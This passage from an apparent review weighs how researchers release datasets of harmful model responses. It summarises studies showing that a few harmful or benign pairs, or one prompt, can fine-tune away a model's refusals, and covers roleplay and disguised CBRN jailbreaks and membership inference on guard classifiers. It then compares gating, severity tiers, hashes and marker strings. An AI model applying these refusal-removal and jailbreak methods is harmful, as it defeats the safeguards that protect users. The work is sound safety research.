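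BeaverTails contains tens of thousands of harmful pairs, hundreds of times more than these experiments used. Someone who knows how to fine-tune a model could write ten pairs by hand or generate them with a model that has no safety training, so withholding a large dataset does little to stop an attacker who needs so few.

The fourth row of the table suggests that the harmful text is even less important. Ten pairs with nothing harmful in them did about as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo as ten harmful ones, and more damage to Llama 2. The models apparently learned to comply with requests in general, and they could learn that from pairs without dangerous information.

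### The withheld pairs and their replacements

Qi and colleagues did not publish their harmful pairs. The text was highly offensive, and they reasoned that other researchers could make a comparable set because the experiment took so few examples.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) wanted to repeat the 100-pair experiment on Llama 2 while developing a defence against harmful fine-tuning. They explain in a footnote to *Representation Noising* that they couldn't get the original pairs, so they took 100 from BeaverTails.

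The replacements barely made the model more harmful. Rosati and colleagues used a classifier that scores the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 1, and the model's average rose only from 0.04 to 0.06. In the original experiment, 100 pairs had made the same model give the most harmful kind of response to 80% of the test prompts. The two teams used different measures, but Rosati and colleagues compared them and found that they broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.77), so scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Rosati and colleagues suspected that the data might explain it.

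This result complicates the claim that any ten or 100 harmful pairs are enough to train a harmful model. Since the original pairs were withheld, Rosati and colleagues couldn't tell whether their attack was weaker because of the pairs or because of something else they had done differently.

Training on more pairs from BeaverTails, either 1,000 or 10,000, raised the average to between 0.47 and 0.74. In two of the three training set-ups, 10,000 pairs worked no better than 1,000.

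Rosati and colleagues had a similar problem with HEx-PHI, the test prompts from the 2023 study, which Qi and colleagues had released without responses. This time, they generated the responses with a model whose refusals they had removed, then checked the responses by hand. Training on 100 of these prompt-response pairs brought the average to 0.74, even on a copy of Llama 2 that had received their defence. The training set-up was different, so the better result may not be due to better pairs.

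Withholding one group's responses therefore gave little protection while other groups were publishing theirs. It gave even less here because the 100 original pairs came from Anthropic's transcripts, which anybody could download. Zhang and colleagues also seem to have had the withheld responses or a reconstruction of them, since they describe their 100 harmful pairs as derived from the 2023 study. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) trained five models on 300 HEx-PHI examples, after which the models answered about 97% of harmful prompts, up from fewer than 9%. HEx-PHI provides only the prompts, so the responses must have come from somewhere else.

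Published responses did make this workaround possible, as a defender of withholding could point out. The model that wrote the new HEx-PHI responses had lost its refusals by training on BeaverTails, so one group's published responses helped turn another group's prompt-only dataset into harmful pairs. But there were other ways to get harmful responses. Rosati and colleagues also tested the version of Llama 2 that Meta had released without safety training. It scored 0.58 before any harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.05 for the chat version, so it could already have written many of the responses.

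Their defence needed many more harmful pairs than the attack in the 2023 study. When they built it with 1,000 pairs, five of their six attacks still brought the average to 0.6 or higher. With 2,500, it held against five of the six. In the HEx-PHI test, it also failed against kinds of data it hadn't seen, until they added 230 examples from HEx-PHI. Withholding responses may therefore hurt some defenders more than attackers, although An and colleagues' defence worked with 500 pairs.

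### Attacks that need no harmful responses

Two findings from 2026 further weaken the case for withholding responses. In February, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *GRP-Obliteration* that a single unlabelled prompt was enough to remove the refusals of fifteen open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues found that training on ordinary answers to mathematics and coding problems can also make a model less safe, though much less so than training on harmful pairs.

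If one prompt is enough, as it was in the Microsoft experiment, an attacker can get what they need from a prompt-only dataset or by writing a prompt themselves. The prompt in that experiment was fairly mild, and no sensible release policy would have kept it secret. Ready-made pairs of prompts and responses are still convenient for supervised fine-tuning, the most familiar way to train a model on examples, but an attacker can use other training methods.

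Microsoft adds that today's safety training does reduce harmful outputs in many real deployments. The danger comes when somebody retrains the model afterwards, which developers of open-weight models can't prevent.

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records may make it less safe without using any harmful data. If the model later gives dangerous answers, that isn't evidence that anybody trained it on a published collection of harmful responses.

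### What the published pairs still save

Published prompt-response pairs save an attacker the work of writing examples or finding an unrestricted model to write the responses. Many datasets are also organized by kind of harm, so somebody who wants a model that writes racial abuse can find examples quickly. These savings matter most to somebody who can follow a fine-tuning guide but has little patience or imagination.

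Even a specialised model may not need much data, though. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 to continue offensive text in an offensive way. Only 351 examples raised its toxicity score from 0.24 to as much as 0.74. Collecting a few hundred insults from the internet would not be difficult.

Publication could slightly help companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because they can compare uploaded data with published datasets and reject any matches. They can't do this with pairs an attacker has written in private. Companies can also screen uploads for harmful content, but OpenAI's screening apparently didn't stop any of the harmful pairs in the 2023 experiments, even though GPT-4 gave all 100 of them the highest harmfulness score when Qi and colleagues used it to judge them.

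Published safe responses also help such a company. When Qi and colleagues added 100 harmful prompts with safe answers to the 100 harmful pairs, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses rated most harmful fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% before training. None of these measures helps with an open-weight model, because the person who downloads it decides what to train it on.

#### Removing refusals and adding knowledge

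Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that "fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". On this account, fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer of new behaviour, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, over existing abilities. Safety training can hide an ability without removing it, and a little more training can bring it back.

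*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) shows the same division in practice. The researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They first produced a version that refused almost nothing and performed about as well as the original on general tests. To make it better at biology and cybersecurity, they had to train it further, in separate stages for each subject.

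A reader can learn little from the weak answers in BeaverTails, but if an attacker uses them to remove the refusals of a much stronger model, that model will answer harmful prompts as well as it is able to. The danger from an old dataset can therefore grow as open-weight models improve. The marginal uplift is still small, because the same attacker could use ten prompt-response pairs of their own.

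To teach a model something it doesn't know, a dataset would need to contain the missing knowledge, and today's public datasets contain little that a recent model lacks. A large collection of expert-checked answers about weapons could be more useful for teaching a model new information.

A published collection of harmful responses could matter more if developers start keeping dangerous knowledge out of their models. O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering the data an open-weight model is first trained on can build in safeguards that are hard to remove. If a model never learned about a weapon, removing its refusals gives an attacker very little. The attacker would then have to supply the knowledge, and published technical answers could save a lot of work.

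#### Evidence of real misuse

None of these studies documents anyone using a published research dataset to build a harmful model and then hurting people with it. Ji and colleagues described the danger as theoretical, and researchers did the harmful fine-tuning in the later experiments. GPT-4chan isn't such a case either, since its developer trained it on forum posts.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because the studies were testing attacks and defences, not investigating crimes. An attacker who retrains a model privately has no reason to disclose the data's source, which would be hard to work out from the model's answers. With so many sources of suitable pairs, we can't tell whether attackers avoid research datasets or use them unnoticed.

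### Accidental use in later models

Published responses could also affect a model whose developer never meant to use them. Companies collect large amounts of text from the internet for pretraining, which may include a dataset posted as ordinary text. Copies in other researchers' collections make this more likely.

The amount of text is tiny compared with pretraining data. If all the answers in BeaverTails are about as long as those in its first release, they total roughly six million words. Large models learn from trillions of words, so one copy of the dataset would make up at most a few words in every million. Much of its content is already widespread on the internet.

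The order of training also matters. In the fine-tuning experiments, the harmful pairs came after the safety training and partly undid it. Pretraining text comes before the safety training, which may correct any harmful behavior the model has learned. The ten-pair result is therefore weak evidence of what ten harmful responses would do among trillions of words of pretraining text.

A model's knowledge might survive later training better than its habits do. If Jain and colleagues are right that later training tends to leave a model's abilities in place, safety training could hide something the model learned from a published response without removing it. The argument for filtering in *Deep Ignorance* also depends on pretraining text having a lasting effect on what a model can do. But that argument is about pretraining data in general, and it doesn't show that training on a research dataset made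 a model more harmful.

Qi and colleagues expect that a model trained mostly on suitable material could still produce harmful text by generalising from what it has learned, though the harm might be less severe. A model could therefore be unsafe even if every research dataset were removed from its pretraining data, and including one would not necessarily make it dangerous.

The evidence on accidental scraping is therefore indirect. A direct test would involve training two otherwise identical models, one with the published responses and one without, then giving both the same safety training and comparing their answers. None of the studies above did this. It would be expensive at full scale, but smaller models might be enough to show whether the effect is worth worrying about.

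Including harmful answers by mistake seems more likely to cause problems in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller and the training comes later. A developer who combines several public datasets might include BeaverTails without noticing that about half its answers are labelled unsafe. Even a few hundred of those answers could make up a noticeable share of the training data. The result might resemble the hidden-example attacks that An and colleagues studied, though the harmful examples would be there by accident. A developer can prevent this fairly easily by filtering the answers by their labels before training, which is harder to do with text scraped for pretraining.

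Publishing only the prompts would avoid these effects of harmful answers, but if a later model trains on the prompts, its developer may no longer be able to use them as a fair test. Encrypting files, or adding marker strings to show that they should be left out of training data, can reduce this risk for both prompts and responses.

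## What do authors release instead of the full text, and what does each choice cost?

An author who has collected harmful responses can attach conditions to the download or withhold only the worst responses. The author can also keep the text private and publish something made from it, such as a trained classifier.

### Open download under a licence

Anyone can download BeaverTails, including the answers its annotators marked as unsafe. Ji and colleagues built it for research on making models safer, and other groups have used it without applying for access.

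The dataset's licence legally restricts how people can use it. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives the licence as CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets people copy, share and adapt the material as long as they credit the authors and don't use it commercially.

A ban on commercial use is poorly suited to preventing harm. A company may need separate permission to sell a guard model trained on BeaverTails, but the ban doesn't cover an individual who trains an abusive chatbot and gives it away.

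Hughes and colleagues used three other datasets whose release pages showed no explicit licence, and relied on the academic terms in the accompanying papers.

### Download behind terms of agreement

Rao and colleagues acknowledged that WildGuardMix could help someone create harmful content. To reduce that risk, they planned to require users to accept terms of agreement before accessing it.

Terms like these add little work for researchers. Anyone who accepts them gets the full dataset, including the harmful responses, and several groups have trained guard models on WildGuardMix. Because the terms are so easy to accept, they do little to stop a determined attacker, who can give a false name and tick the box.

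Access gates still have some use. If people must identify themselves to get the data, the authors know whom to contact when they find an error or somebody's real telephone number in it. A gate should also keep out most programs that collect web pages for pretraining, because they don't usually fill in forms.

But a gate controls access only to the original copy. A researcher can undo the precaution, perhaps without thinking about it, by merging the data into a new collection and posting it without a gate. New safety datasets often borrow entries from older ones, so this seems a likely way for gated responses to become public.

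Rao and colleagues planned to apply the terms to the whole dataset, although harmful responses make up only about a tenth of the training set. An author could leave the prompts and refusals open and restrict access to only the harmful responses. People who needed only the prompts would then have no reason to download the harmful responses.

### Tiers by severity

Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, sort responses by how much they give away. Their benchmark tests whether models reveal restricted biomedical information when a request comes in a respectable form, such as a section of a dissertation. They wrote 480 prompts based on 24 scenarios and gave them to five commercial systems. A program then assigned each of the 2,400 results to a disclosure level:

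| Level | What the response contains | Results | Release plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, refusal | A refusal or a safe alternative | 1,411 | Generally public after routine screening |
| L1, conceptual | General principles, without usable conditions or steps | 123 | Generally public after routine screening |
| L2, detailed | Relevant materials, conditions or some of the steps | 809 | Public, with details removed where necessary |
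| L3, executable | A connected procedure with the main materials, steps and conditions | 57 | Not public; possible access on application |

The counts are calculated from the totals that Zhu and colleagues report for each level and above. L0 includes 93 requests that OpenAI's filters blocked before the model could answer.

The plan withholds few results, since only 2.4% are at L3. The difficult group is L2, which contains a third of the results. A yes-or-no label would put an L2 response in the same class as either a complete procedure or a textbook explanation.

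Zhu and colleagues say they want others to be able to check their methods without receiving unnecessary operational detail. They plan to publish cleaned-up descriptions of the scenarios, prompt templates with placeholders for the sensitive parts, the scoring code and the overall results. They also plan to withhold the unredacted high-risk prompts from the public release, so their tiers apply to prompts as well as responses.

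Researchers can apply for restricted material by stating what they want to study, how they will store the data, and any relevant institutional affiliation. Approved users should agree not to share the material and may receive only the part they need. The policy doesn't specify who decides or how long a decision takes.

#### What the levels leave out

The levels describe how complete an answer looks. Zhu and colleagues say they didn't determine whether the information was fully correct or would work. An L2 response containing the one number an experienced chemist was missing could therefore be more useful to that chemist than an L3 response that is entirely nonsense.

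Someone could also combine pieces from different partial answers. Each scenario has 20 prompts, so the five systems produced 100 responses for it, of which about 34 on average are partial answers (L2). Whoever redacts them has to remove a dangerous detail from every response that contains it, because a single missed copy would reveal it.

The program makes mistakes too. Two people labelled 250 of the responses and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.93. Of the responses they placed at L2 or above, the program caught 91%. If its labels alone decided what to release, the other 9% could be released as harmless, so someone has to read the text during routine screening. The rate may differ across the full dataset, because the sample deliberately included more of the rare levels.

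#### What outsiders can check

Zhu and colleagues say they can release the labels separately from the text. An outsider could then recalculate how often each system gave detailed answers and test whether the differences between systems are larger than chance would explain. But they couldn't check whether the labels are right without seeing the responses.

Outsiders can only partly check the labels from redacted responses, because redaction removes the materials, quantities and ordered steps that the scoring program looks for. An outsider who ran the program on a redacted L2 response might well get L1, and wouldn't know whether the original label was wrong or the redaction had changed the result.

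Redaction should affect research on refusals less, since a refusal usually contains nothing that needs removing. It does the most damage to research on how well judges recognise detailed harmful answers, which are also the answers where judging errors matter most.

### Responses on request

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, keep their whole collection of prompts and responses private and share it on request. To test how much red-teaming results depend on the instructions given to attackers, they wrote 45 versions of the instructions, had a language model attack five open-weight models under each, and collected 20,812 usable prompt-response pairs. Their judge counted about 17% of the responses, roughly 3,600, as successful attacks.

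Some of those responses contained actionable harmful content, including one about making a poison. Feffer and colleagues therefore don't publish the pairs, but will provide them to researchers and to safety teams at the affected developers. They will notify the developers of the five models before releasing anything. Their reproducibility statement lists the pairs among the supplementary material before mentioning these conditions, so a hasty reader might think the pairs are publicly available.

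The paper argues that publishing it adds little risk, because the attack method and the original instructions were already public. Only the general finding about how to write instructions is new.

Sharing the pairs matters because Feffer and colleagues relied on a single judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, for their main results. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). The evidence for this effect was fairly weak after adjusting for other differences (P = 0.042), and the effect might disappear under a judge with a different threshold for harm. Someone with the saved responses could test that in an afternoon by rescoring them with another judge, rather than repeating more than 20,000 attacks.

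On-request access gives authors more control than a form on a website, since they can ask questions and refuse. But other researchers then depend on the authors being willing to help and reachable by email. Rosati and colleagues, for example, had trouble obtaining the withheld fine-tuning pairs. Email addresses can also change when authors move, and Feffer had moved from Carnegie Mellon to Cornell Tech by the time the paper appeared. A well-known laboratory will probably get an answer faster than an unknown student, and an applicant who gets no reply cannot appeal.

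### No harmful answers, and sometimes no prompts

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied how asking a model to play a role can make it answer requests it would normally refuse. Some of their tests produced harmful responses, but they report only overall results. They print the four prompt templates so that others can reproduce the work, and recommend access controls for anything people can run.

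Releasing the prompts without the responses protects readers from the responses but still gives them the attacks. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their work could help people write better jailbreaks. The templates are the easiest part for an attacker to reuse, because one that still works can produce answers to many questions, while an old response answers only one.

Withholding the responses limits other researchers less than it might, because the study used public benchmarks and open-weight models. Another group can generate similar responses and score them, though it can't check the original labels.

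#### A study that withheld its prompts

Prompts aren't always safe to publish either. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, tested ten commercial models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote 200 prompts, added 180 pairs from the existing FORTRESS benchmark, and tried each request directly and in two disguised forms.

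To prevent misuse, Kumar and colleagues withhold their full set of prompts and the code that disguises them. They argue that a detailed description of the method keeps the study reproducible.

Their scoring scheme has a category for unsafe responses that repeat harmful content from the prompt and add nothing of substance. Some questions therefore contain harmful content themselves, which suggests why a prompt can be sensitive even without a response. A question might name an unusual material, or describe most of a plan and ask for the missing step. The disguised versions carry a further risk, since Kumar and colleagues found that they worked much more often than direct requests.

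A description of the method doesn't fully replace the prompts. Another group could write 200 prompts with the same balance of subjects, but the new prompts might be easier or harder for a model to recognise as dangerous. The study tested models from spring 2025, and outsiders can repeat only the part that uses FORTRESS, so they can't run the other prompts on newer models to see whether anything has improved.

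Readers can't clear up problems in the paper either. Each FORTRESS pair has a harmful and a harmless version, and Kumar and colleagues report results for both. But their stated total of 11,400 responses matches using only one version of each pair, since using both would have given 16,800. This may be a slip, but readers can't count the records to find out. They also can't tell how many of the "unsafe" responses merely repeated the prompt.

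Withholding of this kind is fairly common in red teaming. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that some authors printed their instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some never described them. They suggest that authors who can't share the exact wording should at least describe its main features, such as its length, whether it includes examples and whether it defines the harm. Readers still couldn't repeat the experiment, but they could better judge whether two success rates are comparable.

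### Classifier weights without the training data

An author can train a guard model on harmful responses and publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, without publishing the responses. This was already common in 2024. Of the ten other moderation tools that Rao and colleagues compared with WildGuard, eight had downloadable weights, and six of those came without their training data. In 2022, Anthropic did the reverse and published its transcripts but not its harmlessness classifier.

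Weights are enough for anyone who wants to filter a chatbot or compare finished guards, but another group can't use them to correct the labels and retrain the guard.

They can also reveal something about the training data. Hughes and colleagues studied membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a piece of text tries to find out whether a classifier trained on it. Classifiers tend to be more confident about examples they have seen before, so the attacker compares the target with a similar classifier that hasn't seen the text:

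$$s(x,y) = \log f_\theta(x)_y - \log f_{\text{ref}}(x)_y$$

Here $f_\theta(x)_y$ is the target's confidence in the correct label $y$ for the text $x$, and $f_{\text{ref}}(x)_y$ is the other classifier's confidence. Suppose the target is 98% sure that a difficult text is unsafe and the other classifier is only 60% sure. The score is then 0.49, which suggests that the target memorised the text. If they are 99% and 98% sure, the score is only 0.01, because the text is easy and anyone's classifier would get it right. (These confidence figures are invented.)

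Hughes and colleagues trained each classifier on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts, then mixed those prompts with others it hadn't seen. The table gives the percentage of training prompts that the attack identified while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Random guessing would identify 5%. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, while LoRA adds and trains a much smaller set.

| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
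|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.0 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.4 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 32.7 |

The attack worked even better on examples that were difficult for a separate classifier. Hughes and colleagues think a classifier memorises such cases because it can't learn a general rule that covers them. Prompts about controversial topics, for instance, tended to leak more than prompts about financial crime.

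The paper's abstract reports that the new attack recovered 19% of the conversations a classifier had flagged for emotional distress, 3.5 times as many as existing methods alone. But in the appendix, an existing method recovers 18.9% from one classifier trained on that kind of data. The paper therefore gives stronger evidence that these classifiers leak than it does for how much the new attack adds.

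#### Who should worry about the leak

This leak hardly matters for weapon instructions. An attacker must already have the text to test whether a guard model was trained on it, so a positive result adds nothing to what the attacker can do.

An author with transcripts of real people's private conversations can't assume that publishing only the weights of a model trained on the transcripts protects those people. Somebody who has a copy of another person's message about self-harm could use the weights to find out that it was in a company's training data, and perhaps how the company labelled it.

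The BeaverTails experiment used prompts averaging 16 tokens (words or parts of words), without their responses, so it doesn't show how much a guard leaks about longer harmful answers. The training sets were also small, and Hughes and colleagues note that commercial classifiers trained on far more data may memorise differently. They also cite a 2024 paper by Elmahdy and Salem on reconstructing the training data of text classifiers. Reconstruction would be a more serious problem than confirming that a text the attacker already has was in the training data.

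Hughes and colleagues reduced the leak by adding random noise to the classifier's output. Small amounts weakened the attack slightly and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This defense suits a company that runs the classifier on its own computers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the noise.

Changing the training data looks more useful for released weights. Hughes and colleagues found that a classifier leaked more than it had with the original training set when they added exact copies of the examples, and less when they added paraphrases.

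### Hashes of the responses

A standard cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the code to a long text. If an author publishes the hash of every response in an experiment, anyone who later gets the responses on request can confirm that the author hasn't changed them.

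To find texts that are similar but not identical, a program can divide each one into short overlapping phrases and compare the sets of phrases, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity $J$ of two texts is the number of distinct phrases they share divided by the number of distinct phrases in the two texts combined. MinHash estimates $J$ from stored codes called hashes, without the original text. HarmBench, which includes requests for song lyrics and book passages, uses hashes to check whether a model has reproduced the originals, so people can run the test without receiving the copyrighted text.

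Releasing hashes instead of text works for copyright because the harm lies in copying particular words. But two sets of instructions for a burglary could share almost no phrases and be equally useful to a burglar, so a judge can't use a list of hashes to decide whether a new response is harmful. The list also can't be used to train an ordinary guard model.

A hash doesn't always hide a short secret. If a reader knows everything in a response except a telephone number, they can use a computer to try possible numbers until the hash matches. Authors should therefore remove personal details before hashing.

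### Shortened responses

Feffer and colleagues print a few harmful examples but cut them off before the steps that would make them usable. Readers can still see that the model complied and gave technical detail, which is enough to illustrate the finding.

An author could treat a whole dataset this way. Mishra and colleagues' result on partial responses suggests the idea, but they didn't test it.

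Shortened responses would be a poor choice for checking a judge's accuracy, because the correct verdict can depend on the part the author removed. A response may open with a refusal and then give the details anyway, or open with a promise and then give nothing useful.

The right place to cut also varies between responses. A fixed rule, such as keeping the first 30%, might remove all the useful content from one response but leave the main ingredient in the first line of another. An expert could choose where to cut each response, but that is slow, and the expert would have to read all of them.

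### Regeneration scripts

Instead of publishing the responses, an author can publish a regeneration script that runs the prompts through the same models again. Feffer and colleagues come close to this by using fixed random seeds, mostly switching off the randomness in the models' answers, and listing their code and instructions as supplementary material. The five main target models have open weights, so other groups can keep using the same versions.

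Even so, a new run may not produce exactly the same text. The original run lost 1,688 of the planned 22,500 results to technical failures, and a second run might lose different ones. Running the largest model also requires a special compressed version of it and changes to the software that runs it.

A script for Zhu and colleagues' study of commercial systems might still run next year, but it could be testing different models under the same names.

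The new responses also need new labels. For guard training, small differences in wording hardly matter, so a script could serve quite well.

A script may also be more dangerous than the text it replaces, because it can contain a working attack that someone could use on other models and for other requests. This is presumably why Kumar and colleagues kept their code private. Scripts are a better option when the prompts are direct questions and the models are open-weight and already answer them, because the script gives an attacker little beyond convenience.

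### Encrypted archives and marker strings

Authors can also put the responses in an encrypted file and publish the password next to it. This protects against accidental scraping, because a program that collects web pages will normally pick up the page but not the contents of the file. Opening the file takes researchers and attackers alike only an extra minute. If the authors send the password only to people they approve, this becomes another form of release on request.

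A marker string is a long random sequence that authors place in every file. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large benchmark from 2022, carries one for this reason. The marker can also help show whether a model trained on the files, because a model that can complete the sequence has probably trained on them or on other pages that quote it.

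Markers work only if developers look for them and everyone who copies the data keeps them. Someone who converts the responses to a new format can easily drop the marker by accident, but adding one still takes almost no effort.

### The choices compared

Authors can combine these choices. Feffer and colleagues, for example, offer the responses on request and provide their code. The table shows each choice separately, on the assumption that the authors also share any labels they have.

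| Choice | Guard training | Judge validation | Reproduction of results | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open download with a non-commercial licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anyone can read the responses, copy them or train on them |
| Download behind terms of agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Users can lie about their purpose or repost the data |
| Tiers by severity | Partly, with fewer detailed examples | Weakest for the most harmful responses | Statistics, yes; labels only with access to the text | Redaction can miss details, and partial answers can add up |
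| Responses on request | If the authors agree | If the authors agree | If the authors agree | An approved user could leak them |
| Prompts and overall results only | Only with new responses | Only with new responses and labels | Approximate | Published attack prompts may still work |
| Full prompt set withheld too | No | No | Only the parts that use public data | Very little from the data; the description may still suggest attacks |
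| Classifier weights | No, but others can use the finished guard | Others can test this classifier on their own responses | The classifier's behaviour, but not its training | An attacker may confirm that a private text was in the training data |
| Hashes | No | No, except for tests of copying | Can confirm that two groups have the same responses | An attacker may guess short private details |
| Shortened responses | Untested | Poor when the harm comes late | Partial | A badly placed cut can leave useful details |
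| Regeneration script | Yes, after generating and labelling new responses | Only with new labels | Approximate, and worse for commercial models | The script may be a working attack |
| Encrypted archive with a public password and marker strings | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same as open download, with less accidental scraping |
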